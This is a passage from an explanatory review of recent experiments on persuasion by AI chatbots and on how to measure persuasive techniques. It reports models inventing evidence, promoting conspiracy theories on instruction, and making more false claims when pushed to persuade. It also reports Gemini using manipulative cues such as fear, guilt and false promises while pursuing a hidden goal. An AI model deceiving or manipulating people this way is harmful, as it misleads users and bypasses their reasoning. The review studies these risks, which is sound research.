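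*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and much stronger human opponents. Its four preregistered experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 on three questions, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and rated the proposal again. The control group instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something non-political. Participants didn't know whether their partner was human. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

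The AI persuaders included ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all with instructions to persuade by giving information. There were five classes of human persuader:

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection and preparation | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Online workers, no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
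| Professional canvassers | 19 | Median of about 10,000 career conversations; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions; about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Debaters from the previous group, after about 8 more hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had strong incentives to do well. They earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they compared with AI, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They also chose the issues themselves. In their coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's views, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but they improved by 1 point, which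 could have been due to chance.

The last two rows of the table aren't quite comparable. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters is based on AI results from three experiments, while its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters is based only on AI conversations from the same experiment. Calculated the second way, its lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points.

No individual person was more persuasive than the AI either. After an adjustment that pulls extreme individual results towards the average, the most persuasive person had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI in the same two experiments. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to people, depending on the human group.

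AI's lead was larger among people who started with less favourable attitudes. It was 8.7 points for someone at the 25th percentile of initial support and 3.7 points at the 75th. The researchers note that people who already agreed had less room to move.

Dropout after random assignment can also bias such experiments. In the first two experiments, participants who talked to a human were more likely to leave before the second rating. If the people who left differed from those who stayed, the groups were no longer comparable. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated AI's lead under extreme assumptions about who had left, and AI was still ahead. Only about 5 percent of participants had dropped out at this stage, which limits how much dropout could have biased the result.

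### Slowing the AI down

The debaters wrote an average of 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI models averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues added a condition in which the AI had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and write about 51 words per message on average.

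Models don't keep to word limits exactly, so the researchers gave each model a new target every day:

new target = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of its conversations, its target for the rest is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words.

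With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, give or take about 1.7. The limited AI's conversations lasted about as many turns as the unlimited AI's, so people leaving sooner doesn't explain the drop. But the limited AI made only about 12 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with the unlimited AI's 37, which fits other evidence that information density matters.

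The experiment changed speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. When the AI and a champion debater wrote the same amount at the same pace, they persuaded people about equally, which suggests that the AI didn't win by phrasing things better. But a company or campaign that uses a model has no reason to slow it down.

Human persuaders might also be more persuasive with better tools. The researchers blocked pasting for everyone, to keep AI-written messages out of the human conversations, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A campaigner pasting from a file of prepared answers could send far more information per minute than these debaters did.

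### Donations and delay

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money, since participants can move a slider without giving anything up. In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 professional canvassers, or to an AI about a non-political topic. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers instructed Claude to explain what a donation achieves in practice.

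Nobody had a bonus to donate before the conversation, so the researchers couldn't measure earlier giving and instead adjusted for how willing people had said they were to donate. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a difference of 14.7 pence, give or take about 3.4 pence. People who talked to AI were 6 percentage points more likely to give something, but most of the difference came from larger gifts.

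This is better evidence of an effect than a rating, but giving away part of an unexpected £1 is much easier than setting up a monthly payment. The canvassers also had to type, which may not be how they persuade best.

The donation result doesn't necessarily follow from the results on attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, found that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and prompts to give information about the issue had a relative advantage only for attitudes. This is hard to reconcile with O'Keefe's finding that messages' relative effectiveness is much the same for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, charities seeking donations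 should measure them directly.

Most experiments end minutes after the conversation, so they don't show whether a changed opinion lasts long enough to affect a vote the next month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after about four and a half months.

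The researchers argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as attempts to please them. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but less so for the 11 points that disappeared, because both real opinions and polite answers can fade. For someone estimating how AI might affect an election, the drop from 12.9 to 1.9 points matters more than the difference between AI and a debater.

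### Raising and lowering belief in conspiracies

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model can move people away from the truth as easily as towards it. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could take part, so everyone's rating had room to rise or fall. Each participant was then randomly assigned a model that argued either for the theory or against it.

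The study had no control group, because earlier studies with this design had found almost no change among people who talked to AI about something else. The lack of a control group affects the estimate for each group but not the comparison between them. In the first experiment, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, the true effects would be a rise of 11.6 and a fall of 14.1, but the gap between the groups would still be 25.7 points.

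| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Except in the third row, the instructions allowed the models to invent evidence. GPT-4o with its ordinary safeguards tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories about as often as the version without them.

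Telling GPT-4o to be accurate reduced its ability to promote the theories by roughly two-thirds, but hardly affected its ability to argue against them. Part of the reduction arose because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was told to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 percent of the standard model's effect.

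Costello and colleagues tested the accuracy instruction in a separate experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to a model with or without it. Those in the separate experiment were on average about 11 years younger than those who talked to the standard model. Differences between the samples could therefore explain some of the reduction, but they are unlikely to be the main explanation, because arguments against the theories worked about as well in both experiments.

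The instruction also didn't stop the model from misleading people. With it, 5.9 percent of the model's claims in favour of the theories were clearly false, compared with 22.8 percent without it, but belief in the theories still rose. A model can choose suggestive facts and leave out the context that explains them. Every sentence may then pass a fact-check, as in the library leaflet that gives the cost of Sunday opening but not the number of visitors.

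The researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini and Grok. When instructed to promote the theories, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. A developer can therefore build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the other three companies had not done so.

In the first experiment, large changes in belief were more often towards the truth, which the averages don't show. Sixteen percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7 percent who moved as far in the other direction. Arguments against the theories also had a much larger effect on what people said they would post on social media. When another model corrected the false claims straight afterwards, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. These corrections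 were ethically necessary, but they prevented the researchers from finding out how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

### Effect size, truth and deliberation

An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false, yet in the first experiment GPT-4o increased people's belief in them about as much as it decreased it. How much an argument changes belief is therefore not evidence that it is true. Anthropic's 2024 study also supports this conclusion, since the most persuasive of its four prompts was the one that let models make up facts and sources.

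People's impressions of a model aren't a reliable guide to its accuracy either. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, participants thought the model promoting the theory had the stronger arguments. But when the researchers pooled the conversations from all four experiments in which models followed their instructions, the model arguing against the theory got better ratings.

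Experience with a model helps people judge its arguments only when they can find out who was right, which is rarely possible with political arguments. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with either a helpful model, which had argued for the right answer on the earlier questions, or an unhelpful one, which had always argued for the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the helpful model 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the unhelpful model persuaded them 48 percent of the time and the helpful one 38 percent, and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

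Many political questions have no agreed answer to check against. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging a model's influence by whether it resembles the influence of careful discussion. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then gives its opinion again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way to change their minds.

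The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 people discuss them with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models had no instructions to persuade. A quarter of the participants served as a control group and talked about travel instead. The control group was especially important because half of the topics concerned chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with AI. The control group showed no clear sign of this pattern, but it was only a third as large as the main group, so a weak pattern would have been harder to detect.

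Individual opinions on the political questions moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale. This average counts movement in either direction, so it isn't comparable with the effects in the other experiments. If half the participants move up a point and half move down, the average movement is 1 point but the average opinion hasn't changed.

The polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by an average of 0.31 points, while the conversations with AI left the gap between them almost unchanged. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may give users the answers they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they didn't test this.

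Comparing a model's effect on people with the result of a deliberative poll can't prove whether the model influenced them in a good way. The model may have moved people to the same average as the poll by flattery, or by repeating a mistake that was also in the briefing material. The results may also differ because the model's answers included relevant information that the experts left out or that emerged after the poll. The researchers therefore recommend investigating large differences one at a time and advise against training models to match the polls.

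## Experiments that change the wording or the source

An experiment can show that a leaflet changed people's minds without showing which part of it did so. Suppose the library campaign wants to know whether to mention children. It can randomly assign residents to one of two leaflets that differ only in whether they mention children. Any difference in support beyond chance must then come from that mention. But two leaflets that differ in only one way are surprisingly hard to write.

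### Small averages and unpredictable cases

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in message design, such as whether to tell a story or use humour. Each study compared two versions of a message. They expressed the difference between the versions as a correlation, r, which is 0 if both persuade equally well. They calculated the average r for each choice, and the median of the 30 averages was 0.10. With groups of equal size, that is about 0.2 standard deviations, or 5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The real differences may be smaller, since researchers who find no difference are less likely to publish.

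These figures compare two messages with each other, so both may work very well even when the difference between them is small.

A campaign also needs to know how often the choice that is better on average will be better for its own leaflet. Suppose 100 towns each test an emotional leaflet against a plain one, and the emotional leaflet wins by 2 points on average. This average has a standard error of 0.5 points, which measures how far it might be off by chance. The leaflet's true advantage also varies between towns, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Researchers can then calculate two intervals:

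confidence interval ≈ average ± 2 × standard error

prediction interval ≈ average ± 2 × √(standard error² + standard deviation between towns²)

The confidence interval, the plausible range for the average advantage, runs from 1 to 3 points, so the emotional leaflet is almost certainly better on average. The prediction interval, the plausible range for the advantage in the next town, runs from about −4 to 8 points. If the advantages follow a bell curve, the emotional leaflet will do worse than the plain one in about a quarter of towns. If the leaflets were tested in 400 towns, the confidence interval would narrow and run from 1.5 to 2.5 points, but the prediction interval would hardly change, because the towns would still differ from one another.

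O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated both intervals for every choice. A positive r in the table favours the version named first.

| Choice | Average r | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the other side or ignoring it | −0.002 | −0.035 to 0.030 | −0.277 to 0.273 |
| Intense or mild language | 0.018 | −0.043 to 0.079 | −0.195 to 0.230 |
| Story or no story | 0.067 | 0.028 to 0.105 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
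| Strong or weak threat | 0.100 | 0.020 to 0.178 | −0.396 to 0.551 |
| Vivid or dull | 0.150 | 0.090 to 0.210 | −0.168 to 0.440 |
| More or less evidence | 0.225 | 0.182 to 0.268 | 0.040 to 0.395 |
| "Disrupt then reframe" or reframe only | 0.287 | 0.230 to 0.341 | 0.225 to 0.347 |

For 22 of the 30 choices, the confidence interval excluded zero, so one version was reliably better on average. But 28 of the 30 prediction intervals included zero, so for nearly every choice, the version that was better on average could do worse the next time. The two exceptions, in the last two rows, are giving more evidence and "disrupt then reframe", a sales technique in which the seller describes an offer in a confusing way and then calls it a bargain. Only 14 studies with 1,106 people tested "disrupt then reframe", so giving readers more evidence is the safer recommendation for a leaflet.

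Research doesn't yet support firm advice even for a particular audience or medium. When O'Keefe and Hoeken specified one condition, such as print, 97 percent of the prediction intervals included zero. When they specified two, 99 percent did. In print, for example, stories had an average advantage of 0.055, but the prediction interval went as low as −0.127. The analysis could only use conditions that earlier reviewers had recorded and that covered at least ten results, so a better theory of when stories work might still allow firmer advice. Until there is one, campaigns have to test their own drafts.

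### Telling a model how to persuade

Researchers can also vary a model's instructions and let it write the messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after discussing it with a model for an average of nine minutes, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

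For each conversation, chance decided which of eight instructions the model received. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to do one of the following:

- give facts and evidence
- draw out the person's views before arguing ("deep canvassing")
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- appeal to the person's moral values ("moral reframing")
- use devices from British parliamentary debates
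- choose freely among all of these strategies

The instruction to give facts and evidence worked best. Models that received it moved attitudes by 10.60 points compared with the control group, while models with the basic instruction moved them by 8.34. The next-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.37 points. Instructions to use moral reframing or deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

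This result fits O'Keefe and Hoeken's finding that more evidence usually helps. The difference is also small by their standards, since most of the 10.60 points came from having a persuasive conversation at all. The researchers caution that the psychological strategies might work better for human persuaders, because people may see AI as less empathic. Deep canvassing may also have been less effective because the conversations averaged only seven turns, which left little time for arguing after the questions.

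To find out why the information instruction worked, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructions that produced more claims tended to have larger persuasive effects, with a correlation of 0.77. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

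The experiment randomised the instructions but not the number of claims. The information instruction therefore made the messages more persuasive, but the extra claims may not be the reason. A model told to give evidence may also write longer messages, sound more confident or keep closer to the subject. The correlation is also very uncertain, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99, because it is based on only eight instructions within each set of conversations.

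Another result suggests that density is only part of the explanation. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would persuade most, had a Llama model write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the participant the top-ranked one. This made the Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps better claims.

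A direct test would randomise the number of claims while keeping length and tone the same. The later experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues reduced the number of claims the AI made, but it also limited the AI's speed and message length at the same time.

The more persuasive conversations were often less accurate. The researchers used a model with web search to rate each claim from 0 to 100 and counted ratings above 50 as accurate. By this measure, 81 percent of all claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent with the information instruction and 78 percent with the other instructions. GPT-4.5's share was also lower with the information instruction, by 14 percentage points in one experiment and 10 in another.

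False claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no clear extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model that has to produce 25 facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones, and the listener then hears false claims even though they weren't the purpose.

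The choice of strategy also mattered less than the choice of model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower. The researchers treat the two versions as the same size but with different later training. Giving models personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instruction and personal information moved attitudes by 15.9 points, with 30 percent of the claims inaccurate. All of these models are now well behind the best available, so the comparisons between strategies are more useful than the total effects.

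### Changing one technique changes others

Telling a model to use evidence changes many things about its messages, and so does almost any rewrite by a person. Suppose the library's plain leaflet says that 900 people visit on an average Sunday. The campaign asks for an emotional version, and the writer replaces the figure with a story about a girl who does her homework there. Suppose also that the campaign could learn the average support that each of four possible leaflets would produce:

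| | Without the figure | With the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 54 |
| Emotional | 53 | 57 |

Suppose emotional wording raises support by 3 points and including a figure raises it by 4. A campaign tests only a plain leaflet with the figure, which scores 54, against an emotional leaflet without it, which scores 53. Because the leaflets differ in both wording and the figure, the campaign wrongly concludes that emotion lowers support by a point. Recruiting more readers would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

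Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, explain why it is hard to isolate the effect of one feature of a text. They call a feature such as emotional tone a "latent treatment" because researchers can change it only by changing the text. Random assignment makes the readers of two texts comparable, but the texts may still differ in other ways. To attribute an effect to one feature, researchers must assume that the text's other features either don't vary systematically with it or don't affect readers. Economists and epidemiologists make similar assumptions when they can't run an experiment.

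Experiments that compare texts often can't isolate the feature they are meant to test. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles that used texts as treatments in two leading political science journals between 2015 and 2019. In about two-thirds of the 29 survey experiments, a different feature of the text might have caused the effect. One experiment they discuss was meant to test whether appeals to ethnic or community identity increase turnout. Its treatment text made such an appeal and encouraged people to vote, while its control text encouraged them to recycle. If more people voted after reading the treatment text, the cause could have been either the appeal to identity or the reminder of the election.

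Nearly all the survey experiments also used only one text for each condition. Even if a researcher changes nothing but the emotional tone, the result applies to that particular leaflet. Suppose the emotional leaflet with the figure scored 55 instead of 57, because readers who had just read about the girl suspected that the number was part of the sales pitch. Emotion would then add 3 points without the figure but only 1 with it, so no single number would describe the effect of emotion. Interactions like this may be one reason O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction intervals are so wide.

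Fong and Grimmer recommend writing many versions of each condition and measuring their other features. Suppose the campaign writes 20 emotional leaflets, of which 5 include the figure, and 20 plain ones, of which 15 do. Given the scores in the table, the emotional leaflets average 54 and the plain ones 53, so emotion seems to add only 1 point. Comparing emotional and plain leaflets separately among those with the figure and those without it recovers the true 3 points.

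Confounding features are easier to measure in text than in most other subjects of research, because they are all on the page, but it is difficult to think of them all. Researchers can't adjust for everything in the text, because a complete description of an emotional leaflet would also show that it is emotional, and no plain leaflet would match it on every point. They also shouldn't adjust for features that are part of the treatment. For example, adjusting for the hostile tone of attack adverts removes some of what makes them attacks.

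Language models make it easier to write many versions of a text, but they also change things other than the feature being tested. When Pauli and colleagues asked models for more persuasive rewrites, for example, the models sometimes added claims. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) proposes changing how a model internally represents a feature so that the texts it writes differ mainly in that feature. This should reduce the problem, but a quality like civility can consist of many smaller features, any of which might cause the effect on readers.

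*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) describes a different danger, which arises when researchers decide what to measure after seeing the results. The paper uses the term "codebook function" for a rule that turns a text into a label, such as labelling a leaflet emotional if it mentions a child. Suppose the campaign tests 40 leaflets, notices that several of the most successful ones mention grandparents, and adds grandparents to its definition of "emotional". Emotional leaflets will now look more effective, even if the ones that mention grandparents did well by luck.

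Their remedy is to split the data at random, develop the rule on one part, and apply it unchanged to the other part to estimate the effect. With an even split, each step has only half the data. The split also doesn't help with the missing figure, because the leaflets that a rule fixed in advance labels "emotional" may still mostly lack statistics.

### Chatbots with personalities

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on charitable giving, shows how hard it is to change one aspect of style at a time. The researchers gave GPT-4o eight personalities, one for each combination of three contrasts: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Each of 360 people talked for three minutes with one of these chatbots, which asked for a donation to a fictional wildlife charity. Participants then said how much of a virtual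 €10 they would give.

Donations didn't differ significantly between the eight chatbot personalities (p = 0.07). People gave slightly more to the pessimistic chatbots than to the optimistic ones, but that result was also borderline, and the researchers describe the effect as small. Authority and reasoning style made no clear difference.

The researchers argue that the weak results reflect their experimental conditions rather than too few participants. This is doubtful, because they chose the sample size to detect medium effects, and wording usually has small effects. With 180 people in each of two groups, a study would detect a difference of r = 0.10, the typical size in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, only about half the time. Differences among all eight personalities, with about 45 people each, are even harder to detect.

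People who talked to pessimistic chatbots did report a worse mood and rate the chatbot as less trustworthy and less competent. People who gave higher ratings for trust and competence also donated more, so the researchers suggested that personality influences decisions indirectly through these perceptions. But if the ratings had affected donations as strongly as the correlations imply, the pessimistic chatbots' lower ratings would have reduced donations by about €0.55 per person. Instead, these chatbots raised slightly more. As O'Keefe showed for ratings of messages, a correlation across individuals can't establish which version works better.

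The researchers checked how well their instructions had worked. In simulated conversations, the "rational" chatbots used many more numbers than the "emotional" ones, because they had been told to appeal to statistics and research, while the emotional chatbots had been told to use personal stories. The two kinds of chatbot therefore differed in content as well as tone, as with the library's emotional leaflet.

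In a separate check, 193 people talked to a chatbot and tried to identify its personality. They were right about optimism or pessimism 89 percent of the time, but about authority only 59 percent. When a chatbot was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. People also had trouble recognising that a pessimistic chatbot was rational.

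*Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) addresses a separate statistical problem, in which other features of a text affect whether readers perceive the feature under study. A researcher may want to measure the effect of submissive wording or the effect of seeming submissive to readers, and in this experiment the two effects would be quite different.

### The same writer under a different label

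Readers also respond to who they think wrote the text. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot, and others to another participant. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies, with instructions to argue for the opposite of the person's initial opinion. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more.

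In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human. Many said that AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its programming fixes its position. Tomaino concludes that people see little point in arguing with something they think won't change its mind, so they raise fewer objections and become more open to its view. This explanation depends only on what people believe about AI, so it can hold even though chatbots often give way when users push back.

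As in the study of information density, the experiments randomised only one step of this explanation, which was what people believed about their partner. That belief therefore caused the difference in persuasion, but the experiments did not randomise how much people argued. Participants may also have thought that the AI knew more about exercise, which could have led them both to argue less and to change their minds. Researchers could test Tomaino's explanation by randomly assigning some participants to write down their objections to each reply. If people are easier to persuade because they argue less, the AI label should lose much of its advantage in that group.

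The two groups also read different messages, because the model responded to what each person wrote. Someone who objects, for example, gets an answer to the objection. The label can therefore change the text of a conversation as well as how people read it. A researcher who later scored the style of the transcripts might find differences between the groups and wrongly conclude that style had caused the difference in persuasion.

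The effect of a text thus depends on the text itself, who reads it, who they think wrote it and whether they can answer back. A persuasion experiment should therefore report what participants believed about the source. In the experiments with elite debaters, for example, participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. If Tomaino's result also holds for politics, the same models might have persuaded even more people had they been labelled as AI. This would need testing, because people may be more willing to argue with a chatbot about immigration than about when to go for a run.

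## Whether technique counts track changes in readers

Researchers can test whether a technique works by counting how often it appears in texts whose effects somebody has already measured, which is faster than writing matched leaflets and recruiting people to read them. The library campaign could take a thousand of its chatbot's past conversations with residents, mark the appeals to fear in each, and check whether the residents who saw one became more supportive of Sunday opening. The weakness of this method is that the chatbot, rather than chance, determined which residents saw an appeal to fear, based on what each resident said.

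Researchers who compared techniques with outcomes in this way got conflicting results. The counts did little to predict who changed their mind on political questions, but they seemed to account for almost all of the difference between two groups of customers in a book-shopping experiment.

### One index and four outcomes

Gong and colleagues tested whether the scores of their Persuasion Index, which come from word lists and simple patterns, could predict four kinds of outcome. The first test was to pick which of two arguments on the same topic online workers had found more convincing, and the second was to pick which of two such arguments had received the higher rating for quality. The third was to predict whether a reply on ChangeMyView had earned a delta. The fourth used Anthropic's 2024 data to test whether the scores could predict if an argument had moved a particular reader by more than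 one point, leaving out readers who had started at either end of the scale.

For each dataset, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. They used four-fifths of the cases to set the weights and the rest to test them. F1 is hard to interpret without a baseline, so the last column gives the F1 of a program that always outputs "yes" (or always picks the first argument). The reported precision and recall are enough to calculate this baseline.

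| Outcome to predict | Index's accuracy | GPT-4o's accuracy | Index's F1 | F1 of always answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which argument people found more convincing | 0.775 | 0.855 | 0.768 | 0.65 |
| Which argument people rated higher for quality | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.66 |
| Whether a reply earned a delta | 0.585 | 0.528 | 0.588 | 0.69 |
| Whether a reader's attitude moved | 0.533 | 0.328 | 0.432 | 0.49 |

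The Index was good at predicting which argument people would find convincing and poor at everything else. In the attitude data, about 33 percent of the cases were positive, meaning that the reader moved. A program that always answered "yes" would be right 32.8 percent of the time and would find every positive case:

F1 = 2 × 0.328 × 1 / (0.328 + 1) ≈ 0.49

The Index's F1 of 0.432 is lower than that. A program that always answered "no" would also have been more accurate, at 0.67 against the Index's 0.533. That comparison is a little unfair, because Gong and colleagues gave the two outcomes equal weight when they fitted the regression, so it predicts "yes" more often than it would if they had fitted it only for accuracy.

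It is fairer to judge the Index by whether its "yes" answers went to the right cases. According to the reported figures, it gave a "yes" in 54 percent of the cases where the reader moved and 47 percent of those where the reader didn't. About 36 percent of readers moved when the Index predicted they would, and 30 percent when it predicted they wouldn't. This 6-point difference is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction, so the Index may have detected a weak signal or none.

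GPT-4o did best on convincingness and worst on attitude change. It labeled almost every argument in Anthropic's data persuasive, including 98.4 percent of the positive cases and nearly all the negative ones. The researchers asked it only whether the text was persuasive. People and models had written all of these arguments to persuade, so "yes" was a sensible answer about their style, but the researchers scored it as a prediction about one reader.

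The Index predicts some judgements better than others. It reached 0.775 on convincingness but only 0.590 on quality ratings, so its results don't simply divide into success on judgements and failure on effects. With 400 test pairs in each of these datasets, chance can't easily explain the gap. One possible reason is length. When the researchers removed features one dimension at a time, the Index's style dimension was among the most useful for predicting convincingness, and much of its contribution came from the argument's length. People who rate quality may care less about length.

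Predicting a single reader's response is also harder than predicting a crowd's. Each convincingness label combines several people's judgements, while each label in the attitude data depends on one person. If an argument moved one of its three readers but not the other two, any score based on the text alone must be wrong about at least one of them. Some techniques may therefore have a small effect on average, despite the Index's poor result.

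In a simpler version of the regression with only the Index's 15 main scores, the weights changed a good deal from one outcome to the next. When two arguments were otherwise even, one standard deviation more evidence raised an argument's chance of being the more convincing one from 50 to about 62 percent. The same increase raised the chance of a delta by about 4 points and made no measurable difference to attitude change. Words that express commitment, such as "I have already", went with higher convincingness but lower quality. The clearest result in the attitude data was that arguments with more of the Index's propaganda words did slightly worse.

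Gong and colleagues also fitted the weights separately for each debate topic. Talk of future consequences helped arguments about whether a lousy father is better than none, but hurt arguments about whether William Farquhar was the rightful founder of Singapore. Gong and colleagues take such contrasts as a sign that good strategy depends on the topic. That is plausible, but 16 topics and 15 scores make 240 weights, most of them based on 60 or 70 arguments, so some will be large by chance.

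Hoang, Ransom and colleagues (2025) had more success on ChangeMyView with a different kind of feature. In *A Hybrid Theory and Data-driven Approach to Persuasion Detection*, they had three language models rate each reply for eight qualities, including how influential, shareable and attention-holding it was, then trained a program to predict deltas from the ratings. It was right 73 to 82 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56.5 percent for a program that used only word frequencies.

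These ratings are guesses about a reply's likely effect, so we learn little from the result about counting techniques. The 82 percent reached with Gemma 2's ratings is also surprisingly high. When the researchers simply asked Gemma 2 to choose the winning reply, it was right only 57 percent of the time. Labruna and colleagues reached at most 65 percent with a method similar to the ratings. Hoang and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with human ones, and the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

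### Manipulative cues and changed beliefs

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) counted techniques and measured effects in the same conversations. The Google DeepMind researchers tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. About a third considered a public policy, such as live facial recognition by the police. The others chose between two fictional investment funds, one safe and one risky, or between two fictional food supplements.

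They separate a model's propensity to use manipulative cues from its efficacy, which is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. They hold that trying to bypass someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails, so propensity matters in its own right. They call efficacy "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" because a good argument may have changed a participant's mind.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups. In the first ("explicit steering"), the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was told to pursue it with specific manipulative cues. In the second, the model had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive people or make things up. The control group turned over cards that also favoured one side. Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100 before and after, and could then act,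 for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

A model judge searched the replies for eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises, and "othering and maligning" (blaming or disparaging another group). The table gives the results for public policy. A belief counts as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's position moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

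| | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a manipulative cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed the petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
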